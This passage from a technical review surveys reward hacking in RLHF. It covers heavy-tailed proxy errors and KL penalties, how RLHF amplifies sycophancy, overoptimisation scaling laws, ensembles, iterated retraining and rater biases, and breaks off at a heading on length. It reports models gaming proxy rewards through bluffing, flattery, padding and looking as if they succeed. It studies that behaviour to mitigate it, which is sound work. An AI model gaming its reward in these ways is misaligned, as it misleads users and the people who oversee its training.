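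A KL penalty may not prevent it. Suppose the chance that a reply's proxy score exceeds x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1. Scores above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion replies and average 15,000. A policy that behaves as before 99.9% of the time and writes such replies the remaining 0.1% has an average score about 15 points higher. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is only

0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × log(0.999) ≈ 0.02 nats.

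With a standard normal distribution of scores, a gain of 15 points would require a KL divergence of at least 15²/2 = 112.5 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that heavy-tailed scores always allow an arbitrarily large gain at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If true quality is light-tailed, such a small divergence can hardly change it, so users get almost nothing from the higher score. If both quality and error are light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit.

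To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have diverged from the original policy by 13.35 nats and gained less than 0.03 points of reward.

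This is reassuring about those two models, but the researchers could search only a tiny fraction of possible sequences. Their theorem also shows only that bad policies with a low KL divergence exist, and they think training is more likely to increase reward and divergence together. A developer can rule out the problem by capping the reward, but this has a drawback when extreme outcomes matter. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

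If reward models have light-tailed errors, heavy tails don't explain why true scores fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent, as with the bluff, where the same features earn the high reward and make the reply bad. They also mention the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open ones do not.

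### The covariance rule

A simple formula gives the rate at which any trait of the replies changes as optimisation increases. Let k = 1/β be the optimisation pressure and g any measurable trait, such as length, correctness or agreement with the user. Under the ideal policy, the average of g is N/Z, where

N = sum of π₀(y) · g(y) · exp(k·r(y)) and Z = sum of π₀(y) · exp(k·r(y)).

Differentiating with respect to k multiplies each term by r(y). The quotient rule then gives

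d(average g)/dk = average(g·r) − average(g) · average(r) = Cov(g, r),

with all averages taken over the current policy's replies. As pressure rises, a trait grows at the rate of its covariance with the reward.

If g is the reward itself, the covariance is the reward's variance, which cannot be negative, so average reward never falls in the table. If g is true quality, its covariance with the reward is 0.010 at the start, about zero near β = 0.03, and −0.0025 at β = 0.005. By then the vague replies have disappeared, leaving a choice between a careful reply and a bluff with a slightly higher reward. The initial correlation of 0.94 correctly predicted the direction of the first steps, but not of later ones.

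Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the rule to agreement with users' false beliefs. For a yes-or-no trait that appears in a share p of replies, the covariance is

p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it).

Suppose that 20% of replies agree with the user's mistake, and that these all score half a point higher than the replies that correct it. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148, which raises the share from 20% to 97%. If the starting model never agrees, the odds are zero and multiplying them changes nothing. A model that assigns high probability to the correct facts therefore starts with less sycophancy for training to amplify.

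Average rewards determine whether a trait becomes more or less common only when optimisation is weak. Suppose all agreeing replies score 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and 5% score 3. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.15, so weak optimisation makes it more common. But once the optimisation strength k exceeds about 1.36, the few high-scoring corrections get so much weight that agreement becomes rarer than it was at the start. Shapira and colleagues use a general version of this example to show that the direction can reverse. Similarly, in best-of-n sampling, the change in a trait depends on its covariance with a power of the reward's rank, so a large n also gives most weight to the highest-scoring replies.

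### How rater bias becomes sycophancy

The difference in reward comes from the raters. If the Bradley–Terry model describes their choices correctly, the average reward gap equals the average log-odds that they choose an agreeing reply over a corrective one. This average can be negative even when raters prefer agreement most of the time. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies beat corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth is such blatant flattery that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595 = −0.09, so weak optimisation would slightly reduce agreement.

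Shapira and colleagues tested reward models on factual questions where the user either added a hint, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or challenged the model's answer. For each prompt they generated 64 replies under instructions to side with the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three open reward models, with between 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, scored the replies. On most prompts the replies written to be accurate had the higher average reward, but on roughly 30–40% the agreeing replies did. The larger models did no better than the smaller ones.

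Shapira and colleagues then split the prompts by the direction of the reward gap and applied best-of-n sampling to a different language model. Sycophancy increased with n where the reward favoured agreement and decreased where it favoured correction. This was to be expected, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the replies. It is more informative that a gap measured on replies one model wrote to order carried over to replies another model wrote on its own. They also found that a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its starting model.

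The 30–40% figure is an uncertain measure of how often reward models score replies higher for agreeing, because the two sets of replies may have differed in other ways. Instructions to support the user could also produce a warmer or more confident style, which reward models might score higher regardless of agreement, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment.

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any reply that endorses a false belief. The penalty for each prompt is

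β · log(M₁/M₀), or zero if this is negative,

where M₁ and M₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over the starting policy's agreeing and corrective replies. In the example with a constant gap of half a point, the penalty is simply half a point, which holds agreement at its original 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is the closest one, in KL divergence, to the ordinary RLHF policy among all those that don't increase agreement.

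They did not test this formula, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. The correction leaves the starting model's sycophancy in place. It also requires detecting agreement and knowing that the user's belief is false. The detector is another proxy, and a policy trained against it may learn to agree in ways the detector misses, for example by accepting the user's framing without stating the false claim.

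Shapira and colleagues also suggest changing who rates the replies when preference data is collected. A person whose prompt contains a misconception will tend to prefer the reply that shares it. The researchers conjecture that having someone else rate the replies would produce a less sycophantic reward.

### Guarantees for imperfect proxies

Ideally, a proxy would be safe however hard a system optimised it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise its average while lowering the average true reward. They prove that if the system can adopt any probabilistic policy, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two is constant and so doesn't distinguish between policies.

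Optimising a proxy can lower quality even when the proxy ranks individual replies correctly. Suppose three replies have true qualities of 1, 0.9 and 0, and proxy scores of 1, 0.1 and 0. A policy that always gives the second reply has an average quality of 0.9 and an average proxy score of 0.1. A policy that gives the first and third replies half the time each averages 0.5 on both, so switching to it raises the proxy score and lowers quality. Correct ordering would be enough if the system had to pick a single reply, and Skalse and colleagues show that useful unhackable proxies exist when the set of policies is finite.

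Hackability is a worst-case property, so training on a hackable proxy won't necessarily do harm. In the last example, the policy with the highest proxy score always gives the first reply, which is also the best one. The theorem rules out a blanket guarantee for nearly every proxy, including many that would work well in practice.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes that the proxy correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of a reference policy, such as the model before RLHF. This is a weaker and more realistic condition. The paper defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a lower true reward than the reference policy did. By this definition, the three-reply policy at β = 0.005 counts as reward hacking. At β = 0.01, average quality has fallen from its peak to 0.835, but not far enough to count as reward hacking.

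Their guarantee uses the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)² over the starting policy's replies. Measure proxy and quality in standard deviations from their starting averages, and let ρ be their correlation. The proxy is then ρ times quality plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with quality. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy at chi-squared divergence χ² can change the remainder's average by at most √χ². Rearranging gives

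gain in quality ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)) / ρ.

A developer who maximises the proxy minus a suitable multiple of √χ² is therefore maximising a lower bound on true quality. In the three-reply example at β = 0.05, χ² is 0.78. The lower bound on the quality gain is 0.094, and the actual gain is 0.123. If the policy always bluffs, χ² is 99. The bound is then a fall of 2.36 standard deviations, and quality actually falls by 2.26.

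Chi-squared divergence squares the ratio of new to old probabilities, so it rises steeply when a very rare reply becomes common. The policy that gained 15 points from one-in-a-trillion replies has a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about a million. For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often two policies visit each situation, since a small change in individual actions can lead to very different situations. Kwa and colleagues' result implies that a KL penalty has the same weakness with heavy-tailed errors even when it is applied to these visit frequencies.

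The guarantee requires an estimate of ρ, which in turn requires some measurement of true quality on the starting policy's output. The guarantee is also conservative, because a strong chi-squared penalty discourages all replies that the starting policy would very rarely produce, including excellent ones.

### Which way the curve goes

Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always make the result worse. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the simplest case: a proxy that overstates every reply's quality by the same amount still ranks the replies perfectly. Wahi reports that Khalaf and colleagues (2025) found four possible patterns for methods that select among a model's outputs: true quality can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the beginning, or fall and then recover.

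All four occur in the three-reply example if the rewards and starting probabilities stay the same and only the qualities are reassigned among the replies. The first column of the table below lists the qualities of the replies with rewards of 0.48, 0.62 and 0.64, in that order.

| Qualities, from lowest to highest reward | Start | β = 0.05 | β = 0.005 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.504 | 0.597 | 0.757 | 0.9 |
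| 0.6, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.747 | 0.869 | 0.638 | 0.4 |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.747 | 0.611 | 0.495 | 0.4 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.504 | 0.425 | 0.662 | 0.9 |

The average reward changes in the same way in every row, so a developer can't use it to tell which case applies. Stopping early protects quality in the second row but gives up most of the possible gain in the first. In the fourth row, a developer who stopped because quality was falling at β = 0.05 would miss the later improvement, but continuing in the hope of a recovery would be reckless without evidence that the top-scoring replies are good.

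Optimising a proxy can also leave quality unchanged. Wahi reports that in one production system, a revised prompt raised an LLM judge's acceptance rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

In best-of-n sampling, a larger n always shifts the selection towards replies the proxy ranks higher. If average quality rises with proxy rank all the way to the top, increasing n will therefore steadily improve the result. The result can get worse only if average quality falls somewhere along the ranking. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of omitted attributes gives a reason to expect a fall at the top, but that reason is weaker when a developer only picks the best of 16 ordinary replies.

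Theory therefore doesn't determine which curve a given system will follow. That depends on how good the proxy's highest-scoring replies are, and checks on typical output can easily miss this. In the original three-reply example, a random sample of 20 replies has an 82% chance of containing no bluffs. But if a developer took the highest-scoring reply from each of many batches of 100, about 63% of those replies would be bluffs.

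## Experiments with an artificial true reward

To find out when optimisation against a proxy starts to lower true quality, researchers need to estimate that quality at many points along the way, and collecting that many human judgments is too expensive. In their 2022 OpenAI study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human raters with a model. Several later experiments reuse their design.

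### A model in the raters' place

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the gold model, treating its score for an answer as that answer's true quality. They used a policy to generate 100,000 pairs of answers, each pair to the same prompt, and always labelled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or PPO, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores. The gold scores were rescaled to have a variance of 1 and an average of 0 for the starting policy.

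One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one that scored highest on a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge", with 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Among 100 answers, the highest-scoring was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Results for a single prompt vary erratically, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

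### Two formulas for the rise and fall

The average gold score rose and then fell under both methods. Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by d = √KL, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. Two simple formulas fitted the average gold score R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α determines how fast the score climbs at first, and β determines how strongly it bends back down. The researchers found the formulas by trying several candidates on their data and had no derivation for them. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to that point.

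The score peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n the derivative is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at d = α/2β, where it reaches α²/4β. For reinforcement learning the derivative is α − β − β log d, which is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1). At that point α − β log d equals β, so the score is β · exp(α/β − 1).

Take α = 1 and β = 0.2 as illustrative coefficients for best-of-n. The formula then gives:

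| Answers drawn (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The score peaks at about 1,400 draws per prompt. Reaching the peak takes nearly 90 times as many draws as stopping at 16 and adds 0.26 points, and continuing to 60,000 draws lowers the score by only 0.09. The score would fall back to its starting level only at d = 5, which takes some 200 billion draws. With coefficients like these, a developer would run out of money long before best-of-n did serious harm.

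Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the score peaks at 0.74 when d = e² ≈ 7.4, or 55 nats, and falls back to zero at 403 nats. The peak's position is very sensitive to β. Lowering β to 0.08 moves the peak to 245 nats and raises it to 1.25, so a developer who estimated β at 0.1 when it was really 0.08 would stop training far too early.

The strongest evidence for the best-of-n formula is a successful prediction. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats) and found that the new gold scores followed it. The proxy score rose roughly in line with d, but not closely enough for a satisfactory fit.

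### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so optimisation could go further before the gold score began to fall. The coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α worked for every size, and only β changed. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, which is the extremal Goodhart effect. If so, larger reward models score unfamiliar answers more accurately.

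More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold of roughly 2,000. A model that gives both answers in a comparison an even chance has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Reward models trained on 2,000 comparisons had a loss of 0.686, barely better than guessing. Four passes over the same comparisons lowered it only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Larger reward models improved faster above the threshold but did not need substantially less data to reach it. This contradicted other internal results at OpenAI, so the threshold may be specific to the set-up.

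The researchers compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found no sign that the larger one exploited the reward model's mistakes sooner, although a more capable policy might be expected to. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Two sizes provide limited evidence of a trend, and both models are weak by current standards.

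PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold score and to overshoot it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* compares several methods with the highest reward possible at a given KL divergence. In its tests on summarisation and safety, best-of-n came close to that limit, while PPO, DPO and GRPO (another reinforcement learning algorithm) fell well short. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard different methods have optimised. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, best-of-n and PPO looked much more alike, although PPO peaked at a higher gold score.

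The KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence. It only made training settle earlier, so stopping an unpenalised run early would have given the same gold score. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the other training settings.

### Methods without a separate reward model

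*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports the same rise and fall in performance for DPO and similar methods, even though they have no separate reward model to over-optimise. The researchers trained models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of the KL constraint. Instead of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

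Loosening the constraint improved the summaries up to a point and then made them worse. Many loosely constrained runs peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model began to get worse almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data support a rise followed by a fall but don't determine the exact shape of the curve.

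These methods have no reward model, so the cause can't be a reward model scoring unfamiliar answers during training. The proposed explanation is that the comparisons leave too much undetermined. For a given pair, the DPO loss depends only on how the policy has changed the odds between the two answers. Suppose that one rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared either with C. If the starting policy gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. Both 50%, 50% and 0% for A, B and C and 5%, 5% and 90% meet this condition, so the data don't prevent the policy from almost always answering C, however bad C is. In a small simulation, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences that were absent from the data.

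The usual training statistics were of little use for predicting the decline. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs was clearly related to the quality of the summaries. The decline also remained after correcting for answer length, so the models were exploiting more than a preference for long answers.

These results come from a slightly different kind of experiment, in which GPT-4 evaluated the summaries but did not produce the training labels. Some of the measured decline could therefore reflect differences between GPT-4's preferences and those of the original raters.

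### How much gain the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one. They argue that with M comparisons between answers and a KL budget of K nats, the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K). The smaller term sets the limit, so raising only the other one, whether by collecting more comparisons or by letting the policy move further from its starting point, doesn't increase the gain.

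The proof assumes a simplified setting in which every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The starting policy chooses among the suitable responses independently of their rewards. Let Δ be the average gain of a policy trained on the comparisons.

The KL budget sets one limit on Δ. A standard inequality states that the average of any quantity f under a new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. Taking f as t times the difference between a response's reward and the mean, for any positive t, gives

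tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the right-hand side as small as possible, gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

The data set another limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the policy knows nothing about the rest. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt. The best of m independent draws from a normal distribution is on average no more than σ√(2 log m) above the mean, so even a policy that always found the best suitable response could gain only about that much, with m = 2pM. Combining the two limits gives

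Δ ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

To show that a policy can get close to this upper limit, Aouad and colleagues pick about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which takes no more than M comparisons and gives the complete order of the responses. The policy then draws up to e^K of the suitable ones at random and answers with the best. Its gain is at least a constant times σ√min{K, log(p√(2M))}, which has the same form as the upper limit because log √(2M) is half of log 2M. The argument also works with noisy labels, because with many comparisons, the share that each response wins gives a good enough ranking.

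The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A thousand times as many comparisons would justify about 7 more nats. But the theorem doesn't explain why quality falls after the peak. The proxy in the proof is the correct expected reward given the comparisons, and optimising it harder never lowers average quality. The decline must come from something the proof leaves out, such as a reward model that misjudges answers unlike those it has seen.

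For the test, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label comparisons, then trained proxies with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion or 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of them. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy could achieve by best-of-n. They also reweighted the same answers by exp(reward/β), which imitates ideal training under a KL penalty.

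For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, the √log M curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold scores. A log M curve did almost as well, at 99.0%, while a √M curve explained 80.3% and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. Statistical tests favoured √log M for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, but not for the smallest. When the labels were noisy, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √log M.

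As M goes from 600 to 300,000, log M rises from 6.4 to 12.6, and its square root rises from 2.53 to 3.55. If both curves are scaled to start and end at the same height, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise, so telling them apart would require a much wider range of M. Returns diminish steeply in either case. Under the pure √log M law, doubling the number of comparisons from 300,000 would add less than 3% to the gain.

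Part of the improvement may come from a wider range of subjects rather than from more comparisons, because the larger datasets also covered more prompts. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model and trained no policy, so it is unclear whether the law holds for reinforcement learning, where the answers change.

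### Combining several reward models

If different reward models overrate different answers, a developer can train several and distrust the answers on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea in Gao and colleagues' design with openly available models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold model. Each ensemble had five proxies, trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

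They compared three ways of combining the five scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The made-up scores below show how the results differ when the penalty is half the variance.

| Scores from five reward models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
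| 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

One model greatly overrates the answer in the first row, which is enough to raise its mean score above that of the answer in the second row. The two cautious rules rank the second-row answer higher. No rule can detect the error if all five models overrate an answer, as they might in the third row.

With best-of-n, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimisation under either cautious rule at up to 12,500 draws, but averaging the reward models' scores did lead to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. All three rules ended with higher gold scores than single reward models did, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.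 Four reward models were enough for most of the benefit.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduces the rise and fall in gold score under PPO with a different family of models. It also describes a more efficient ensemble of three small output layers on one shared network, which reached about the same gold score as three complete reward models.

Ensembles seem to help less when the labels come from people. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on human comparisons and used a larger reward model to evaluate the results. They pretrained five models on ordinary text with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one on the comparisons five times, again with different seeds. The 25 resulting reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but two with different pretraining picked different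 winners from the same 16 answers more than half the time.

Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were pretrained separately. On a summarisation task, best-of-n with a single reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. The rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and to 90% with one whose members were pretrained separately. Under reinforcement learning, the evaluator's score still fell in some runs while the training reward rose. This happened most often with single reward models, and with separately pretrained ensembles it happened only at the smallest size.

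Eisenstein and colleagues then found five undesirable behaviors that the ensembles had failed to prevent. Policies trained to be helpful wrote about half their answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Policies trained to write good summaries doubled the length of their summaries and copied much more from the original text. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. In each case, all the members of the ensemble gave higher scores to outputs that showed the behavior.

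Averaging reward models reduces only the errors that differ between them, so shared errors remain. Suppose each model's error has a shared part and an individual part, each with a variance of 0.5. The average of five models has an error variance of 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6, down from 1.0 for a single model. With a thousand models it would still be about 0.5. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves the corresponding result for trained policies. If the reward models' errors average out to zero, the policy trained on their mean approaches the ideal one as the ensemble grows. If they share a bias, it approaches the policy that the bias favours. The paper contains no experiments with ensembles, but the result matches what Eisenstein and colleagues saw.

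Models that learn from the same comparisons are likely to share errors, such as extending a slight preference for longer summaries to lengths that no rater saw. Shared errors also weaken evaluation. Eisenstein and colleagues first used an evaluator that had learned from the same comparisons as the proxies, and it missed some cases in which quality fell during reinforcement learning. They found more of these cases when they replaced it with a language model that had not seen the preference data.

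### Retraining on fresh labels

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons between rounds of optimisation. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, its final score is

k · R(d/k) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The gain over a single round is β · d · log k. In the earlier example, with α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and d = 7.4, splitting the same distance into four rounds would raise the gold score from 0.74 to 1.76. Taken literally, the formula implies that each further round can add as much as the first, because the highest value of k · R(d/k) is k times the highest value of R. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to break down when the rounds became too short.

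Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the process for four rounds. They used the same gold model as Coste and colleagues. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their proxies had 70 million or 160 million. In each round, the latest policy answered each of 1,000 instructions twice and the gold model labelled the pairs of answers. The researchers then trained a new proxy and optimised a policy against it with PPO.

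The reward model's errors shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the policy's KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats. In later rounds, it stayed above that level even at high KL divergences, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed. The improvement slowed after the third round, although Gao and colleagues' formula, read literally, implies that it would not. A small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth round.

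Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Proxies trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first proxy, which had the same number, so it must help that the comparisons involve the kind of answers the policy now gives. Pooling may also help by adding data, since the last pooled proxy had 4,000 comparisons. When the proxies were small, averaging the scores of old and new ones was no better than using the newest one. With larger proxies, averaging did nearly as well as pooling.

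The policy's own errors were more persistent. The best results came from discarding the optimised policy after each round and starting again from the original one. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, while training the proxies on a sample of the comparisons from all rounds, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below the starting level in the third and fourth. The same data led to steady improvement when the policy started afresh each round. Starting each round from a blend of the previous round's initial and final weights produced improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

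Gao and colleagues' calculation applies to a policy that continues from its latest version each round, which is the approach that failed here. The results probably differ because of the length of the rounds. The calculation assumes short steps with fresh labels after each, while Wolf and colleagues ran 6,000 steps of PPO per round with a very weak KL penalty, so the policy had often passed its peak before new labels arrived. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory similarly requires people to update the proxy before the system has moved far. This experiment does not show whether continuing from the latest policy works with shorter rounds.

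### Errors in the gold model itself

A gold model is fixed, consistent and correct by definition, unlike the people it replaces. The gold model in the 2022 experiments was a proxy too, trained on the choices of InstructGPT's contractors, and the experiments measured how well smaller models imitated it. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that this design can't detect overoptimisation caused by the gap between the labels and what people really want. As an example of such overoptimisation, they cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

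The riddle about holes and water shows the same problem on a small scale. At n = 30,000, the selected answer was a sentence describing a pothole as a weakness in a road that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored this answer 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48. By the experiment's standard, the pothole answer is better, and a proxy that preferred it would count as accurate.

This limits what the remedies can achieve. Larger reward models, more comparisons, ensembles and retraining all reduced overoptimisation in these experiments by making the proxy match the source of its labels more closely. With human annotators, the same remedies would also make the proxy reproduce the annotators' mistakes more reliably. Fresh labels could even make the problem worse, because annotators would be judging answers from a policy that has already learned what appeals to them. The gold model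 in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, applied the same standard in every round.

The sizes of the effects don't carry over directly to real training either. The gold model in the 2022 study had 2,000 times as many parameters as the smallest proxies, and a developer who used a larger reward model would expect a later peak. But a real system can lose quality through the raters' mistakes as well as the reward model's. Estimating the loss from raters' mistakes requires comparing their choices with answers whose quality is known independently.

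## Studies of human raters and of reward models trained on their choices

Researchers try to find raters' mistakes by comparing ordinary ratings with a more careful check or by identifying features, such as length, that predict which answer raters choose. Both kinds of study suggest that raters penalise obvious faults more reliably than faults they could find only by looking something up.

### Errors that overall scores miss

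In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to score 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts from the original datasets. A separate group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition or refusal of a reasonable request.

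The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source material had much smaller effects, so training a model on these scores would discourage refusals more than false statements. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but each occurred in fewer than 1% of texts. Harmful content and bad grammar might well matter to raters if they were more common.

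As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included in some pairs a text written for a different prompt. Annotators correctly marked these texts as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though neither kind of error depends on the prompt. The researchers suspect that annotators form a quick overall impression and let it influence their more specific judgments.

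### Confident wording

In a second experiment, hidden instructions told the models to answer either assertively or cautiously. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error. Crowdworkers noticed too few factual errors overall, missing more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. By the researchers' count, cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary answers, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more.

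Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), though this could be partly because good answers tend to sound confident. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. The models differed in other ways too, so Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness. They also acknowledge that their own error checks were not strictly unbiased. Their crowdworkers were all native English speakers, but *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) also reports misplaced trust in other languages.

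Reward models have a similar bias against hedged answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) argues that an unbiased reward model should score a direct correct answer highest, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. All the models it tested preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Adding an expression of uncertainty to the correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. A correction method reduced the bias in every model.

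Replacing human raters with an LLM judge can reverse the bias against hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a dataset in which GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, rated the answers. When the two answers in a pair were similar in length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedging expressions, such as "likely", as the rejected ones.

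A fixed preference for or against hedging is a poor guide because hedging's value depends on where the hedges appear. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of an AI partner's wrong contributions. When the researchers added hedges to only the wrong contributions, people accepted 34% of them, and acceptance of correct contributions did not change significantly. But when the AI's own uncertainty determined where hedges appeared, 13 of the 42 hedged contributions were correct, and the hedges had no significant effect on acceptance.

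### Length

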